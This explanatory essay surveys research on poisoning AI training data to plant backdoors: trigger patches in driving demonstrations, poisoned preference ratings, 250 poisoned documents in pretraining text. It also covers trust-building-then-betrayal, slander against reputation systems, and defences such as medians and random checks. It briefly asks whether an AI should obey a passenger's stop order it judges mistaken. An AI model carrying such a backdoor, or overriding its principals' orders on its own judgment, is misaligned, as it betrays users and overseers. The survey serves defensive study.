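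A public dispute in November concerned whether people should choose to give AI decision-making power. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give such power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that two rivals reacted critically. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

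Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security is worth giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Suleyman agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

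Amodei's argument is about who has the authority to decide, since a more efficient decision can still be illegitimate. But he also distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that carries out a task, such as driving a car. People would decide where the car goes, and the AI would decide how to get there. This distinction doesn't settle what the AI should do when a passenger orders the car to stop and the AI is confident that stopping is a mistake.

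## Malicious demonstrators and poisoned training data

An attacker wants the agent to fail, whereas a passenger who mistakenly orders a self-driving car to stop almost never wants a crash. Attackers can also plan around whatever method the agent uses to judge people. Some corrupt the demonstrations, ratings or text a system learns from, which researchers call *poisoning*. Others behave well until the system trusts them, then mislead it.

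Many poisoning attacks aim to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger the system behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

### Poisoned demonstrations

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained a program to play a driving game by behaviour cloning. They added a small red patch to 2.3% of the recorded images, all from moments when the demonstrator was accelerating, and left the demonstrator's actions unchanged. The program drove about as well as one trained on the original recordings, scoring 839 points against 841. But when the patch appeared, it accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for the other program.

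The attack did the most damage when the attacker chose when to show the patch. Showing it 100 times at random lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, whereas showing it at critical moments lowered the score to −4,732. A method that rates demonstrators by the quality of their actions would probably miss this attack, because every recorded action was the expert's own.

It is harder to make a robot carry out a different task, such as fetching a cup when its user asked for a bowl. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that poisoned 1% of a robot's demonstrations. In one set of tests, two earlier attacks got the robot to complete the attacker's task 8% and 15% of the time. The paper's new attack succeeded 86% of the time, and the robot still completed 95% of its normal tasks. But the new attack assumes that the attacker also controls the training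 procedure, so the 86% figure applies to the risk of using a finished model from a dishonest supplier. The lower figures are a better guide to the risk of accepting a few bad demonstrations.

### Poisoned ratings

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences in two steps. First, a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Then reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

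Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who prefers the more harmful reply whenever the prompt contains a secret word. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 conversations, reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer reply from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Corrupting the chatbot itself took about 5% of the comparisons, or 3% if the attacker wanted harmful replies on only one topic. Rando and Tramèr think that training the chatbot with the reward model gives some protection because the attacker can't choose or rate the replies the chatbot writes during that training.

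Some later training methods skip the separate reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to get harmful replies from a chatbot trained this way, although the attacker could inspect the model to pick the most effective examples. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a more reassuring theoretical analysis, which shows that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a large number of them.

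Careless raters do less harm than coordinated ones, because random errors don't all push in the same direction. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected replies in randomly chosen pairs. Halving the average gap between the scores of good and bad replies required swapping 16% of the labels for one reward model and 33% for a larger one.

An attacker may not need a job as a rater, since some companies also train on feedback from ordinary users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the replies, and who tried to make a model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. When 200 of 2,000 ratings were poisoned, the model chose the false statement over the true one 51% to 65% of the time, up from 5%. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings still had a strong effect among 10,000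 honest ones.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions with the original 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already tends to do than teach it a new falsehood. The models tested were small, with 7 billion parameters, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test.

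Ratings can mislead a model even when every rater is honest. Suppose Alice is quick to call health advice unsafe and Bob is quick to call political answers unsafe. Someone who wants a stricter model can send the health questions to Alice and the political ones to Bob. Each still rates the same number of answers and says what they think. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tested this with existing ratings of chatbot replies. In one test, choosing who rated which replies raised the share of new replies that the trained model called unsafe from 16% to 72%, but in another only from 0% to 5%. Estimating the raters' honesty could not detect this, because the bias comes from which answers each person rated. In a separate test with videos of road hazards, assigning some of the videos by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the effect.

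### Poisoned text

Language models learn first from huge amounts of public text, and anyone can publish some of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They added documents to the training data to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

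The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave them no extra protection. When the researchers instead trained an existing chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and the experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a subtler one.

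Rando and Tramèr's earlier experiments with ratings suggested instead that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. The attack worked less well when they trained twice on data with 3% poison than when they trained once on data with 5%. Hillel and colleagues' results with ratings are closer to Souly and colleagues' results with text. Whether the share or the number matters more may depend on the training method, but a small percentage of poison is not in itself a reason to feel safe.

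Adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

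Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. By analogy, suppose every meal you have eaten at a friend's house was salty, and Ana cooked all of them. You can't tell whether to blame Ana or the house. If you blame the house, you won't expect salty food from Ana elsewhere. If Ben had cooked a few good meals in the same kitchen, you would have reason to blame Ana. In the experiment, the clean lists are like Ben's meals because the model can learn from them that writing numbers doesn't go with German, which leaves only the name Michael as the explanation.

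The effect also occurred without hidden signals in lists of numbers. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed cheating on tests and included an instruction that encouraged it. Adding clean training examples raised the rate of harmful answers to other questions asked with that instruction from 7% to 16%. Not all clean data had this effect. It was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

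Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. This is compatible with Clarke and colleagues' finding, because they mixed clean text with the poison instead of training on it afterward. But a developer who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding it to the rest of the training data.

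### Earning trust in order to betray it

An attacker who deals with an agent directly can exploit the agent's record of who has been right by behaving well at first. Under the simple track-record rule, 50 good acts give a source a score of 0.98, and one harmful act lowers it only to 0.96, so the attacker can do a great deal of harm before the agent stops listening.

Several systems are designed to make trust fall faster. *Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) describes giving recent or important results more weight. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence for groups of AI agents, lets trust rise slowly and collapse after one clearly harmful act. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval as a cautious estimate for important decisions. This table applies simple versions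 of these ideas to a source with 50 good acts.

| Rule | Score after 50 good acts | After one harmful act | Harmful acts needed to fall below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple record | 0.98 | 0.96 | 51 |
| Cautious estimate | 0.93 | 0.90 | 33 |
| Old results fade by 10% each time | 0.92 | 0.83 | 7 |
| Each harmful act counts as ten | 0.98 | 0.82 | 6 |

The cautious estimate helps against a hasty attacker but does little against a patient one. An agent with three good acts out of three scores 0.80 under the simple rule but only 0.44 under the cautious one. The system also keeps a separate record for each subject, so an agent can't use the trust it earned by writing good code to make its medical advice more trusted.

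Harsher rules also punish honest mistakes. If each harmful act counts as ten, a source that is right 95% of the time scores about 0.66. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru describe this trade-off in computer networks in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. Systems that resist sudden changes of behaviour have more difficulty accepting newcomers or forgiving past faults, and may refuse service to an honest computer that only had a bad connection.

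### Making honest people look unreliable

An attacker can also spread false reports about a source so that others stop trusting it, which *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls *bad-mouthing*. An agent that believes such reports stops listening to the people who could have warned it about the attacker.

Suppose an honest adviser has been right 18 times out of 20, which gives a score of 0.86. One false complaint lowers it to 0.83, but 30 lower it to 0.37. An agent that treats anyone scoring below 0.5 as an anti-expert would then do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. The adviser would be better off returning under a new name, since a stranger starts at 0.5. Attackers with ruined reputations can do the same.

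*A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) likewise considers a lone slanderer almost harmless and sees groups as the real danger. It recommends giving second-hand reports less weight. If each report counted a tenth as much as something the agent had seen itself, the 30 complaints would lower the adviser's score only to 0.76. A system could also ignore complaints and count only praise. Hoffman and colleagues point out that this makes slander impossible but leaves honest users unable to object when attackers praise each other.

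Defences against betrayal can make slander easier. If an agent gives harmful acts ten times the usual weight, false reports of harm get that weight too, and three false complaints can lower trust as much as 30 would otherwise. The agent therefore needs to confirm that the harm happened before it applies the harsher rule. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a method that changes trust only after an outside check of the outcome.

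Poisoned text could discredit honest people without naming any of them. In the earlier example of an agent that judged an adviser by its own opinions, three disagreements cut the agent's trust in the adviser from 0.80 to 0.08. If an attacker had planted those opinions, the adviser would lose the agent's trust by correcting them. No experiment described here combines planted opinions with this loss of trust, but each occurs separately.

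Slandering a person becomes dangerous if the agent checks how often that person has been right before obeying their order to stop. The slander should have no effect if the agent obeys because of the person's authority.

### Medians and what they discard

When several people estimate the same quantity, an agent can limit the influence of liars by taking the median, which is the middle value, or a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest. Suppose five honest drivers estimate that a journey will take 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 minutes, and every attacker says 300. The median is 32 minutes with four attackers, but 300 with six.

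| Attackers | Plain average | Average without the two highest and two lowest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 107 | 31 | 31 |
| 3 | 131 | 98 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 150 | 139 | 32 |
| 6 | 177 | 185 | 300 |

The trimmed average fails as soon as there are more attackers than it trims at one end. The median fails only once attackers make up half the group, but before that they can push it to the most extreme honest answer. That matters little here, because the honest drivers nearly agree. If their estimates had ranged from 20 to 60 minutes, four attackers could have moved the median to 60. Once attackers are in the majority, the agent can't tell who is honest from the answers alone.

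Medians have drawbacks even when nobody is lying. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, a median needs about 57% more sources than an average to be equally precise. A single outlying answer also barely moves a median, whether it comes from a liar or an expert. If eight drivers say a trip will take about 30 minutes and a ninth, who knows that a bridge has closed, says 60, the median stays at about 30.

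Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, adapted the median to imitation learning. Their program divides the recorded actions at random into small batches and measures how badly its current policy fits each one. It then learns from the batch in the middle of the ranking. (The full method ranks batches by the difference in fit between two competing policies.) The batches have to be small enough for most of them to contain no corrupted examples:

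batch size ≤ 1 / (3 × share of corrupted examples)

If 10% of the examples are corrupt, a batch can hold three, and the chance that all three are clean is 0.9³, or 73%.

In tests on four simulated bodies, this method earned nearly as much reward with up to 20% of the actions corrupted as ordinary behaviour cloning did with perfect demonstrations. Ordinary cloning failed badly on the corrupted data. The theoretical guarantee applies only when less than half the data is corrupt. The corrupted actions in the tests were extreme or random, so they fitted the expert's policy poorly. The method might not detect Kalra and colleagues' red patch, which accompanied good actions.

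The paper compares this method with one that repeatedly gives less weight to actions that are unlikely under its current policy. This reweighting can wrongly discount a genuine, informative example because the program hasn't learned it yet. The paper doesn't measure how much good guidance the reweighting loses, and choosing the middle batch may have a similar weakness. If only 2% of driving demonstrations show how to handle ice, batches that contain them will tend to fit poorly, so the program will seldom learn from them.

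### Checks, caps and stakes

LEOS-IL, the 2026 method that asks an expert to check a few labels, could learn from recordings in which nine actions out of ten were bad. Such checks help even when honest sources are in the minority, as long as the attacker can't corrupt them or predict which cases they will cover. If an agent checks a share *c* of cases at random, the chance of catching a source that lies *k* times is

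1 − (1 − c)^k

Checking a random 5% of cases gives a 92% chance of catching a source that lies 50 times, but only a 5% chance of catching one that lies once. Random checks are also unlikely to find a backdoor, since the checked cases probably won't contain the trigger.

Limiting each source's influence protects against betrayal even if no one detects it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, describe ten AI agents that vote on the answer to a maths problem. Three of them have earned excellent reputations and now submit the same wrong answer. If these three each have a score of 0.98 and the seven honest agents each have 0.80, the liars win with a combined log-odds weight of 11.7 to 9.7. If scores were capped at 0.90, the liars' weight would fall to 6.6 and the honest agents would win.

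A source with a score of 0.98 should outvote two sources with scores of 0.80, but the cap prevents this, which is another way a correct minority can be overruled.

MiniRep limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same language model and examines each new answer instead of relying on reputation alone. On maths problems, it was right 66.8% of the time without attackers and 62.0% on average under attack, while the best results among its rivals were 59.3% and 54.4%. On other tasks, its results without attackers were mixed. *Among Us* (2026) also found that groups of language models resisted malicious members better when each model contributed only a small share of the final output.

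A cap works only if the attacker can't pretend to be many sources. If a company let each user contribute at most ten ratings to training, an attacker would need ten accounts to submit the 100 poisoned ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. That is a small obstacle unless accounts are hard to get. MiniRep similarly assumes that the system knows which agents share a model.

An attacker can also keep a spotless record by being honest when little is at stake. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes sellers who deal fairly in small transactions and cheat in large ones. Love and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious adviser could use the same strategy against CLUE, their advice-taking agent.

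One remedy is to weight each past result by its stakes relative to those of the present decision. Fifty honest $1 deals would then count as only 0.05 of an honest deal when the next one is worth $1,000. The seller's score would be (0.05 + 1) / (0.05 + 2), or 0.51, almost the same as a stranger's. To reach 0.90, the seller would first have to deal honestly in $8,000 worth of goods, which makes the betrayal much more expensive to prepare.

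Under the same rule, a care robot would treat an honest nurse as a stranger the first time she warned it about an emergency, even if she had often been right about routine matters. If the robot ignored her, the patient could die. The robot would do better to take any safe precaution at once and check the warning, since her low score means only that it has no evidence about her in emergencies.
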